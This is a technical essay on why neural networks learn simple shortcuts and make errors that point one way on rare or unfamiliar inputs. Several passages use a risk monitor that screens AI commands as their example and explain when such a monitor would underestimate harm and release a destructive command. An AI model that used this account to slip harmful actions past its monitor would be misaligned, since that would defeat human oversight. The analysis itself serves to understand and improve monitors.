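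To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. They then scored how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left the score at 1.0, while shuffling only the simple coordinate cut it to 0.5. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and also when 249 complex features accompanied the simple one. When the simple coordinate was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they could learn them.

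In one image experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy from the digits and ignored the vehicles, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the vehicles alone. Shuffling the vehicles did not change the classifiers' confidence, so a developer could not have used low confidence to find images in which the digit and the vehicle disagreed.

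In another experiment, the simple feature was a worse predictor than the complex ones. A classifier using only the simple feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the seven-slab features could reach 100%. Fully connected networks of six sizes had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, which fell to about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, rather than learning the slabs.

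Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data, puts nearly all its weight on the simple coordinate. Ensembles did not solve the problem because none of the independently trained networks used the complex features.

These datasets make the choice between features unusually stark because researchers built each feature separately. In natural data, many features overlap and partially predict the label, so a network is less likely to use one and ignore the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers relied on composite datasets like these because they had no general definition of a feature. The paper rigorously defines the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

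### Shortcuts and gradient starvation

A *shortcut feature* is an easily learned cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails in other conditions. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He was responding to signals that his trainer gave unknowingly. Asking him more questions would not have revealed this as long as the trainer was present and knew the answers.

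*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, recounts this case and explains how a shortcut can stop a network from learning anything else. Consider a network that learns chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Following the arrows gives zero training loss, but it is useless in a new game. For a label $y$ of $-1$ or $1$ and a network output $z$, the usual classification loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$. Each parameter's update from this example is proportional to

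$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{yz}}.$$

Before training, $z$ is near 0 and $g$ is about 0.5. Once the network has learned the arrows well enough that $yz=5$, $g$ has fallen to 0.0067. $g$ also multiplies the updates to parameters that could have learned to read the board. Those parameters now learn about 75 times more slowly than at the start, and about 11,000 times more slowly at $yz=10$.

With the squared-error loss and fixed kernel described earlier, each error pattern shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others, but with the classification loss, the features interact. Pezeshki and colleagues prove, for two features that occur in the same examples, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. Their proof assumes a very wide network and a small penalty on the size of the parameters. In a two-dimensional demonstration, shifting the points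 slightly allowed a straight line to separate the classes, and the network then ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, other optimizers and standard regularisation methods did not change this.

Starvation does not affect examples on which the shortcut fails. If the arrow points to the wrong move and $yz=-5$, then $g$ is 0.993, close to its maximum. A shortcut is therefore most likely to persist when it works on almost all the training data, leaving so few exceptions that the network can memorise them.

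An experiment with coloured digits shows how badly a shortcut can fail. Networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0% test accuracy.

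Colour was also the better predictor during training, giving about 85% accuracy when shape could give at most 75%, so this result does not isolate a preference for simplicity. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps $yz$ small and so keeps $g$ from vanishing. This network reached 68.4% test accuracy. It still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes and relied on them more when the two disagreed. Because they tuned the penalty on the test conditions, the score overstates how well the method would work against an unknown shortcut. Even so, the result is good evidence that the ordinary network could have learned the shapes from the same images.

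### Simplicity as compression

Gradient starvation explains how a shortcut can block a better feature, but not how much data would make a network switch to the better one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) proposes an answer based on the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it.

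Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples whose inputs they already have. You first send a prediction rule $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits. Then you send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. A label to which the rule gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. If $h(p)$ is the average cost per label, the whole message takes

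$$J(p)=L(p)+N\,h(p)$$

bits. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the labels grows with the amount of data. A learner that minimises the total will use a cheap, inaccurate rule when $N$ is small. It switches from a shortcut to a more complex rule when

$$N>\frac{L(\text{complex})-L(\text{shortcut})}{h(\text{shortcut})-h(\text{complex})}.$$

Suppose a shortcut for judging commands takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. With 90% confidence in each prediction, encoding a label takes 0.469 bits on average. A full rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and is right 99% of the time. With 99% confidence, encoding a label takes 0.081 bits on average.

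| Training examples | Total with the shortcut (bits) | Total with the full rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 2,081 |
| 4,900 | 2,398 | 2,396 |
| 10,000 | 4,790 | 2,808 |

The full rule takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.388 bits per label, so its total description becomes shorter after about 4,900 examples. When exceptions to the shortcut are rarer, the switch to the full rule takes more examples. If the shortcut failed on only one command in a thousand and the full rule never failed, the full rule would save about 0.011 bits per label, and the switch would come after roughly 167,000 examples.

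To test the account, Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ for a neural network. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned that feature. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Defining simplicity by ease of learning makes the explanation partly circular, but it can still be tested, because measurements on each feature alone must predict when a network will switch between features that occur together.

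Marty and colleagues again used coloured digits, this time with small fully connected networks. In one setting, the shape determined the label exactly and the colour matched it 75% of the time. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape at about the predicted point. The switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt one. Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colours less reliable caused the networks to switch with less data, as expected.

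More data can also lead a network away from a robust rule. In another setting, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, but a column of pixels at the edge of each image showed how to decode the colour. A network that memorised 100 such pixel patterns could predict every label. The networks used shape when trained on intermediate amounts of data and switched to the pixel patterns when trained on more, even though the patterns would be useless on images from other sources.

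This account changes which mistakes count as approximation errors. Encoding a rule in $L$ bits amounts to giving it a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, so a 10-bit difference in total length means odds of about 1,000 to 1 between two rules. In the 1,000-example case in the table above, an ideal predictor with this prior would also follow the shortcut almost completely. Its mistakes on the exceptions would come from the prior and the lack of data, so better optimisation would not remove them.

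The same reasoning complicates the experiment in which networks relied on a feature with 95% accuracy. That feature was uninformative on a tenth of the examples, which adds about 0.1 bits per label, so the seven-slab rule needs ten examples to offset each extra bit in its own description. Shah and colleagues gave the networks enough data to learn the slabs alone, but that may not have been enough for the seven-slab rule to shorten the total description of rule and labels.

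### Transformers prefer functions of low sensitivity

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a preference that is easiest to state for Boolean functions. The *sensitivity* of a function $f$ of $n$ bits is

$$I[f]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_x\big(f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big),$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. It is the average number of bits whose flip would change the output. A constant function has sensitivity 0. The majority of five bits has sensitivity 1.875. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, $n$.

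Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, cite several earlier studies which found that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. To test how this preference affects learning from inputs with errors, they trained networks on inputs with randomly flipped bits but correct labels, then tested them on clean inputs. When the target was the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise.

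On randomly chosen functions of a few bits, however, transformers typically failed on clean inputs even though their accuracy on noisy ones was close to the best possible. Peters and colleagues explain that the best predictor for noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function. Suppose a command does harm only if three conditions all hold, each condition is equally likely to hold or not, and each recorded condition is wrong a quarter of the time. Even when all three are recorded as holding, the chance that they all really hold is $0.75^3$, or 42%, so "harmless" is always the best guess. A network that learns to always predict "harmless" has the best attainable accuracy on noisy records, but it will miss every harmful command even when the records are clean.

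Parity is the extreme case. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with uniformly random parameters almost surely fails to compute parity once the input is long enough. This is because almost all such transformers have some inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, while flipping a bit always changes parity. The theorem covers random parameters and long inputs, so it does not show what training can find. The theory also rules out the function that returns the first bit, yet transformers learn that function reliably at moderate lengths.

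Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on a parity task in which about half of the $d$ input bits mattered. With training fixed at 10,000 steps, fully connected networks learned the task reliably up to $d=16$ from 8,000 examples and up to $d=22$ from 80,000. Transformers also learned $d=16$ from 8,000 examples but did worse with more examples. With 80,000 examples and $d=18$, a transformer was right on only 50.6% of its training data. When larger datasets came with more training steps, transformers learned longer parities, up to $d=20$, so the main limit was the speed of learning.

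In another of Paren's experiments, five easy features each predicted the label 60% of the time and one long parity predicted it perfectly. When every batch contained fresh examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often failed to learn the parity. Overall, the transformers did better than the fully connected networks with noisy features and worse with complex ones. The comparison is not strict, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

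### Changing the architecture or the optimizer

If simplicity bias comes partly from a network's design, changing the design should change what the network learns easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the fixed non-linear functions inside a transformer with curves fitted to a particular task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition, the new networks learned two to three times faster on the same data. Most of the benefits disappeared on other algorithmic tasks, where many of the redesigned networks did worse than a standard transformer. The gains on ordinary text were small, which suggests the standard design already suits language fairly well.

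The optimizer matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, which makes the update equally large in every direction that it changes. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest component of the data first and then the others one after another, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

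To see how this affects shortcuts, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, with its position indicating the correct label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and scored better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, networks trained with Muon scored better on those images. Gradient descent favours the stronger feature in the data, which is not always the shortcut.

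Learning everything at once also had a drawback. In another task, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared one hidden layer, and the networks trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the common rule and handled all 49, but those trained with the simplified Muon memorised the training pairings.

Experiments with larger image models also suggest that the best strength of the bias depends on the task. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike those used for fine-tuning but were less resistant to deliberate attacks. They measured the bias by comparing a model's responses to coarse and fine image detail. This comparison involves frequencies within the image, so it is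 at best an indirect measure of how quickly the learned function varies.

### Does the bias lie in the network or in the data?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are biased toward patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, rather than toward simplicity itself. Simple patterns may be more common in the data because they are more common in nature or because of how people collect data. The progression from single tokens to pairs and triples fits either explanation, because a particular triple is both more complex and rarer than the tokens in it.

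How often a feature appears in the data clearly affects learning, separately from how simple the feature is. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term "gradient starvation", analysed a network whose inputs always contained one feature and only sometimes contained another. The common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one. Basri and colleagues also found that networks learn the same wave more slowly where data are sparse, even though the wave is equally complex everywhere.

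But frequency cannot explain everything. The networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled at random favoured simple functions before training on any data. The redesigned transformers of Teney and colleagues learned faster from the same examples, so the difference must come from the network. In the slab experiments, every feature was present in every example. Frequency could still play a role there, because each band of a slab contains only some of the examples, so each part of the complex rule gets less data than the single cut. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, even in data built for the purpose.

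The network and the data therefore both contribute, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in large models trained on natural data. The difference matters when repairing a monitor. If the correct rule is much more complex than a shortcut that works almost as well, adding a few examples of a rare kind of command may not be enough. The monitor may keep using the shortcut until the training data contains enough exceptions for it to learn the more complex rule, or until developers remove the shortcut from the data.

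## How do these biases produce errors that point one way?

A network that has not learned some fine detail or rare exception still gives an answer for the inputs involved. That answer depends on what the network did learn, such as the values at similar inputs or the average over the training data. If these answers are too low for most inputs of some kind, or too high for most of them, the errors on those inputs will mostly point one way.

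### Smoothing lowers peaks and raises troughs

Because networks learn slowly varying parts of a target first, a partly trained network returns something like a blurred copy of it. Blurring replaces each value $f(x)$ with an average of the values around $x$. Suppose the average runs over displacements $u$ with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For small displacements,

$$f(x+u)\approx f(x)+u\,f'(x)+\tfrac12u^2f''(x).$$

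Averaging removes the middle term, since displacements to the left and right cancel, and turns $u^2$ into $s^2$. The blurred function $\bar f$ therefore has the error

$$\bar f(x)-f(x)\approx\frac{s^2}{2}f''(x).$$

The second derivative $f''$ is negative at the top of a peak, so peaks come out too low. It is positive at the bottom of a trough, so troughs come out too high. It is zero on a straight slope, so straight slopes are unchanged. *Function Estimation Using Data Adaptive Kernel Estimation* (2018), a tutorial on estimating functions by local averaging, uses the same kind of expansion and recommends averaging over a narrower window where the function varies faster.

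Suppose the risk of a command depends on one quantity $x$ and equals $0.9\,e^{-x^2/2}$, a bump of height 0.9 and width 1 (its standard deviation). Blurring it with a bell curve of width 2 gives a bump of width $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}=\sqrt5$. The bump's area stays the same, so its height falls to $0.9/\sqrt5$, or about 0.40.

| Distance from the peak | True risk | Blurred estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
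| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.16 | +0.15 |

The sign changes at a distance of about 1.4. (The short formula only works for blurs that are narrow compared with the bump. Here it would predict a drop of 1.8 at the peak.)

The same blurred function can make a monitor look too permissive or too cautious, depending on the product's cut-off. If the monitor blocks commands with an estimated risk above 0.5, it blocks nothing, although the true risk exceeds 0.5 out to a distance of 1.1. If it blocks above 0.1, it blocks everything out to a distance of 3.7, when 2.1 would be correct.

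Real networks do not apply a bell-shaped blur. If training leaves a sharp cutoff between the frequencies the network has learned and those it has not, the output ripples on either side of the peak, and the errors there change sign several times. The peak of the bump still comes out too low, because the missing frequencies would all have added to its height.

Networks with the ReLU activation also make one-sided errors because their output consists of straight pieces. A straight line between two points on a curve lies above the curve where the curve bends upward and below it where the curve bends downward, so the errors have the same signs as those from blurring. For a piece of width $h$, the gap between the line and a curve $f$ is at most about $h^2|f''|/8$. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted $x^2$ with small networks of fixed width. Going from 5 to 150 training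 points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the breakpoints. In regions with little data the pieces stay wide, and a piece twice as wide can have four times the error.

However, trained networks do not pass through the curve at their breakpoints. When a curve bends upward, the straight piece with the smallest maximum error runs below it at both ends and above it in the middle. The errors that Rocha and colleagues measured also crossed zero repeatedly. The sign of the error is therefore most reliable for a detail much narrower than the pieces, such as a sharp peak that the network has missed entirely.

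### Averaging over details that the input does not show

A perfect learner would also average away some details. Take one input $x$, let $m$ be the mean outcome for that input, and let $g$ be the prediction. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g)^2\mid x\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x)+(m-g)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the prediction, so the best prediction is the mean, $g=m$. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) proves the general result and treats it as a limitation of networks trained on squared error, because a single mean cannot represent several distinct possibilities.

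Suppose the text of a command does not show whether a variable is set. In 95% of cases the command deletes nothing that matters, and in 5% it deletes 10,000 files. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 500 files. This is 500 too high in most cases and 9,500 too low in the rest, so the errors cancel on average. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, zero, which is never too high and is 500 files too low on average. Like the Guardian's weighted loss, absolute error can therefore produce a directional error even in a network that has learned everything the data contain.

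A network that outputs a whole probability distribution can represent both possibilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses this point to dispute the idea that language models "regress to the mean". It argues that training teaches them a distribution of continuations for each context, including rare ones, and that bland answers usually come from product choices such as always taking the most likely next word. This is correct about training, but the way an answer is chosen from the distribution can still make errors point one way. A model with the right distribution for the delete command would answer "no files lost" every time if its developers always took the most likely answer.

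Averaging also occurs when the input is a noisy measurement. Suppose $y=\beta x$, but the network sees $x$ with an added random error. If $\sigma_{\text{range}}$ is the spread of the true inputs and $\sigma_x$ the spread of the measurement errors, a straight line fitted to the data has on average the slope

$$\beta\cdot\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_x/\sigma_{\text{range}})^2}.$$

Measurement errors in the inputs spread the points out horizontally but not vertically, which makes the fitted line shallower. The model then predicts high values too low and low values too high. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting (2024) derived this effect for astronomical data and showed that it persists even with perfect labels and evenly spread training examples. More data would not remove it either.

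Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, then tested networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The slope of predicted against true values was about 0.9 when the spread of the inputs was three times that of the measurement error, about 0.5 when the two were equal, and about 0.1 when the measurement error was about three times the spread of the inputs. Penalising large weights made no difference. Estimating the true inputs together with the network's parameters corrected much of the compression, provided the measurement error was less than about half the spread of the inputs.

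Ting calls this compression a bias, and it is one if the aim is to recover the law connecting $x$ and $y$. But for a predictor that will always receive equally noisy readings, the compressed answer is close to the best available. It becomes a mistake when later readings are cleaner, as with the transformers that Peters and colleagues trained on noisy bits and tested on clean ones. It is also a mistake when someone uses the predictions to compare groups. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) considers poverty maps that a network produces from satellite images. The predictions shrink toward the values most common in the training data, so a comparison of places with and without an aid programme would understate the programme's effect, which an observer could mistake for hostility to aid.

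### Reversion to the base rate

Smoothing and averaging concern inputs that resemble the training data, but networks also often drift toward one fixed answer on inputs that differ from it. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this answer the "optimal constant solution", the one that would minimize average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, and for squared error, it is the average label. For a network that predicts both a mean and a spread, it is the average label with a wide spread.

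Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They used three losses: the usual classification loss, squared error, and a likelihood loss for networks that predict a mean and a spread. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was a small transformer. The test inputs included photographs with added noise or blur, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a separate simple model to distinguish it from the training data. Under all three losses, the easier the test set was to distinguish, the closer the networks' answers were to the constant.

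The text result is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the answers closer to the constant.

The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, the later layers of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of internal features. Features of familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions, while features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer. Second, the output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds, and in the networks examined, these constants alone produced almost exactly the best constant answer. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in digit and photograph classifiers and proved related results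 for a simplified class of deep networks. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses the kernel described earlier to reach a compatible conclusion, that an input receives only weak or ambiguous corrections from training if its gradients resemble those of no training example.

Reversion has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the answers moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted when they blurred the photographs, but gave higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A shortcut feature can thus override reversion if the unfamiliar input contains its cue.

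If a risk monitor is trained on actions of which 2.9% do harm, full reversion means it returns about 2.9% for any very unfamiliar action. This is far too low for a new kind of action that does harm 20% of the time and too high for a new kind that never does. Under the weighted loss described earlier, which counts missed harms ten times as much, the best constant score rises to 23%. The monitor would then score the harmful kind slightly above its true risk.

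An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much this choice affects behaviour. Networks had to name an object or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Networks that predicted the reward of each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because their predictions fell back on the average reward for naming any given class, which was low (−3.5 with ten classes). Ordinary classifiers fell back on class frequencies instead and almost never abstained.

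### Tests on language models

A fine-tuned network can fall back on the typical answer among its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, rather than the average over all of them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for questions on familiar material, but were always B or C for questions on unfamiliar material. On new questions, the less the model knew about the subject, the closer its answers came to an even split between B and C.

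The same held for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. Half of the familiar examples were correct answers in every version. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct answers, the predicted reward for unfamiliar answers drifted toward 1, and when they were all incorrect, it drifted toward 0. A small part of the fine-tuning data can therefore determine whether a reward model scores unfamiliar answers too high or too low. Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones when another model was trained on the scores.

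Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for reversion in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, at sizes from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. In every model examined, one direction in the final layer's weights encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. The predicted probability of a token $w$ then splits into two factors,

$$p(w)\propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L(w),$$

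where $p_{\text{freq}}(w)$ is the token's overall frequency, $L(w)$ is the contribution of the context, and the exponent $\lambda$ shows how far the model relies on frequency. If the context favours two tokens equally and one is 100 times as common, the model rates it 100 times as likely at $\lambda=1$, 10 times at $\lambda=0.5$, and no more likely at $\lambda=0$.

On encyclopedia articles, $\lambda$ was high at the start and fell as the context built up. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and rose again where they spliced in a different article. So the models relied on token frequencies when they had little information, not just when the text was short. Larger models generally relied on frequency less. In Llama 3.1 70B, $\lambda$ dropped below zero in long passages, meaning the model made common tokens less likely. Reversion to the base rate therefore extends to fairly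 recent language models, but its strength varies, and a large model with plenty of context can show a slight bias against common tokens. These results concern single tokens and do not directly show how a model will answer a question about an unusual risk.

### When answers run away instead

Some networks continue a trend beyond their training data instead of reverting. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. A ReLU network continues in a straight line past its last breakpoint. If its slope near $x=3$ is about 6, it predicts about 27 at $x=6$, where the correct value is 36. A network with the GELU activation, common in transformers, predicted about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the correct value is 40,000.

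If the true curve bends upward, a network that joins its training points with straight lines will overestimate between them, and one that continues in a straight line past the last point will underestimate there. For example, if a harm accelerates with the size of an operation, a network could slightly overestimate the harm for ordinary sizes and badly underestimate it for sizes larger than any in the training data.

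Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between these results and reversion to the kind of network. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, keep outputs bounded. Runaway answers require an unbounded output and, typically, few inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) supports part of this by proving that one layer of a common type of normalization keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. But normalization cannot be the whole explanation for reversion, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues found the same shrinking features in networks without it.

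Rocha and colleagues consider reversion the more dangerous of the two failures in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible mid-range answer than an absurd one.

### Why the errors cancel over the training data

Most networks can add a constant to their output. Write $f_i$ for the prediction on training example $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome and $c$ for the added constant. If training has found the constant with the lowest squared error, the derivative with respect to $c$ is zero:

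$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\sum_i\tfrac12\,(f_i+c-y_i)^2=\sum_i(f_i+c-y_i)=0.$$

So the errors sum to zero. This also holds for errors in predicted probabilities under the usual unweighted classification loss, when the constant is added before the output is converted to a probability.

Insurers call this the balance property because it makes total predicted claims equal total observed claims. Classical regression models have this property when the loss matches the function that converts the model's output into a prediction, but generally not otherwise (Wüthrich, 2026, *The Balance Property*).

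The balance means that underestimates on rare cases come with overestimates elsewhere. The monitor's constant estimate of 2.9% was far too low for the 100 unusual actions and slightly too high for the 900 routine ones. An observer will easily notice the underestimates and miss the offsetting errors, which are small and spread over many actions.

The same argument extends beyond the constant to any feature $\phi$ that feeds directly into the output with an adjustable weight. Setting the derivative for that weight to zero gives $\sum_i(f_i-y_i)\,\phi_i=0$. A feature that equals 1 for unusual actions and 0 for all others would therefore make the errors on unusual actions sum to zero. A directional error can remain on that class in the training data only if the network has no such feature, if training has not finished adjusting its weight, or if something else in the training, such as a penalty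 on large weights, keeps the weight from reaching the value where the errors cancel.

Training is often stopped early, and *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) describes it as well known that this leaves networks biased. It rescales the predictions to restore the balance, so that total predictions match total observed claims. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) does the same for its networks, whereas its linear regression satisfies the balance property without rescaling. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that neural networks and boosted decision trees generally underestimate total claims by a significant amount, even on the training data. Early stopping alone can cause an insurer's network to predict too few claims, even when nothing in its training favours low prices.

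Language models have a version of the same property. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers all the responses to which a model assigns more than a certain probability. If scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained model's probabilities for these responses should therefore be about right on average. This argument applies to the initial training on text. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, which is to reward a model for its answers, and GPT-4 was well calibrated beforehand but less so afterward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise predicts calibration only for models trained on the standard text-prediction loss, and only on questions like those in the training data.

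Every version of the argument is restricted to familiar data, because the errors cancel only when cases occur in the same proportions as in training. If half of the actions in use are unusual, instead of one in ten, a constant prediction of 2.9% is too low by 7.6 points on average. The network has not changed, but the new mix contains a smaller share of the routine cases whose overestimates offset the underestimates.

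### The forecaster's dilemma

Prediction errors can appear one-sided because of how people select the cases they examine. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) uses the case to illustrate that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict disaster.

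Suppose each outcome is the sum of a signal that the forecaster knows and noise that nobody can know, $y=\mu+\varepsilon$. Both vary around zero with variance 1 and follow the normal distribution. The ideal forecast is $\mu$. Now pick out the cases in which the outcome was 3. An outcome that high usually needed a high signal and lucky noise together, and since the two vary equally, each contributes half on average:

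$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid y=3]=\frac{1}{1+1}\times3=1.5.$$

The ideal forecasts for these cases average 1.5, half of what happened, so the forecaster appears to understate extremes. But among the cases where the forecast was 1.5, the outcomes average exactly 1.5. The same calculation gives Ting's slope of 0.5 for measurement error as large as the spread of the inputs, because that slope also compares predictions with the true values.

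Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which noise made up two thirds of the variance. An ideal forecaster knew the signal, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

The effect is even stronger for probabilities. If a perfect monitor gives a 1% chance of harm to each of the 900 routine actions and 20% to each of the 100 unusual ones, about 29 actions do harm, 9 routine and 20 unusual. The monitor's average estimate for those 29 is 14%, so its estimates would look far too low in every incident report, although none of them could have been better.

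*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the prediction and averaging the outcomes in each group. Grouping by anything else known before the outcome, such as the type of command, is also safe. The "identifiable class" in the definition of a directional error must therefore be one that an observer could pick out in advance, such as unusual commands, but not commands that turned out to do harm.

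### Predicting the sign in a new case

To predict the sign of an error, a researcher first defines the class of cases without using the outcomes. The researcher then works out what the network would answer if it lacked the detail in question, and subtracts the correct answer. A positive difference predicts overestimates, and a negative difference predicts underestimates.

The network's likely answer depends on where the inputs lie relative to the training data. Close to the training data, it is roughly the average answer for inputs that look similar, or for inputs with the same cue if the network relies on a shortcut. For very unfamiliar inputs, a classifier will probably give the constant answer that minimizes its training loss, or, after fine-tuning, the typical label of the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. A network with unbounded output and few input variables will probably continue the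 last trend in a straight line.

A monitor that has merely failed to learn the exceptions should judge a rare command by the commands that look like it. For example, a command might delete system files because a variable is unset. Nearly all commands that look like it are harmless, so the monitor should underestimate the harm and release it. Another command might wipe a whole disk inside a disposable test machine, which does no harm. Most commands that look like it are harmful, so the monitor should overestimate the harm and block it.

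Sometimes the rule doesn't predict the direction of the error. Suppose a new kind of command does harm 10% of the time, commands that resemble it do harm 30% of the time, and the base rate is 2.9%. The estimate will be too high if the network treats the command as familiar and too low if it treats it as unfamiliar. The only way to find out which is to measure how the network responds to such commands.

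## What do AI weather forecasts show about errors on extremes?

AI weather models are the best-measured case of one-sided errors in neural networks, because anyone can check their global forecasts against the actual weather within days. Many of these models underestimate the heat of heatwaves and the strength of storms. Their training rewards only agreement with past weather and doesn't depend on how people use the forecasts, so nobody attributes these errors to a preference for mild weather.

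### Why a blurred forecast scores better

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, is typical of the first generation of AI weather models. It takes two successive snapshots of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, as about 86 million numbers on a grid with quarter-degree spacing. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. It was trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its training loss is the average squared difference between the forecast and ERA5.

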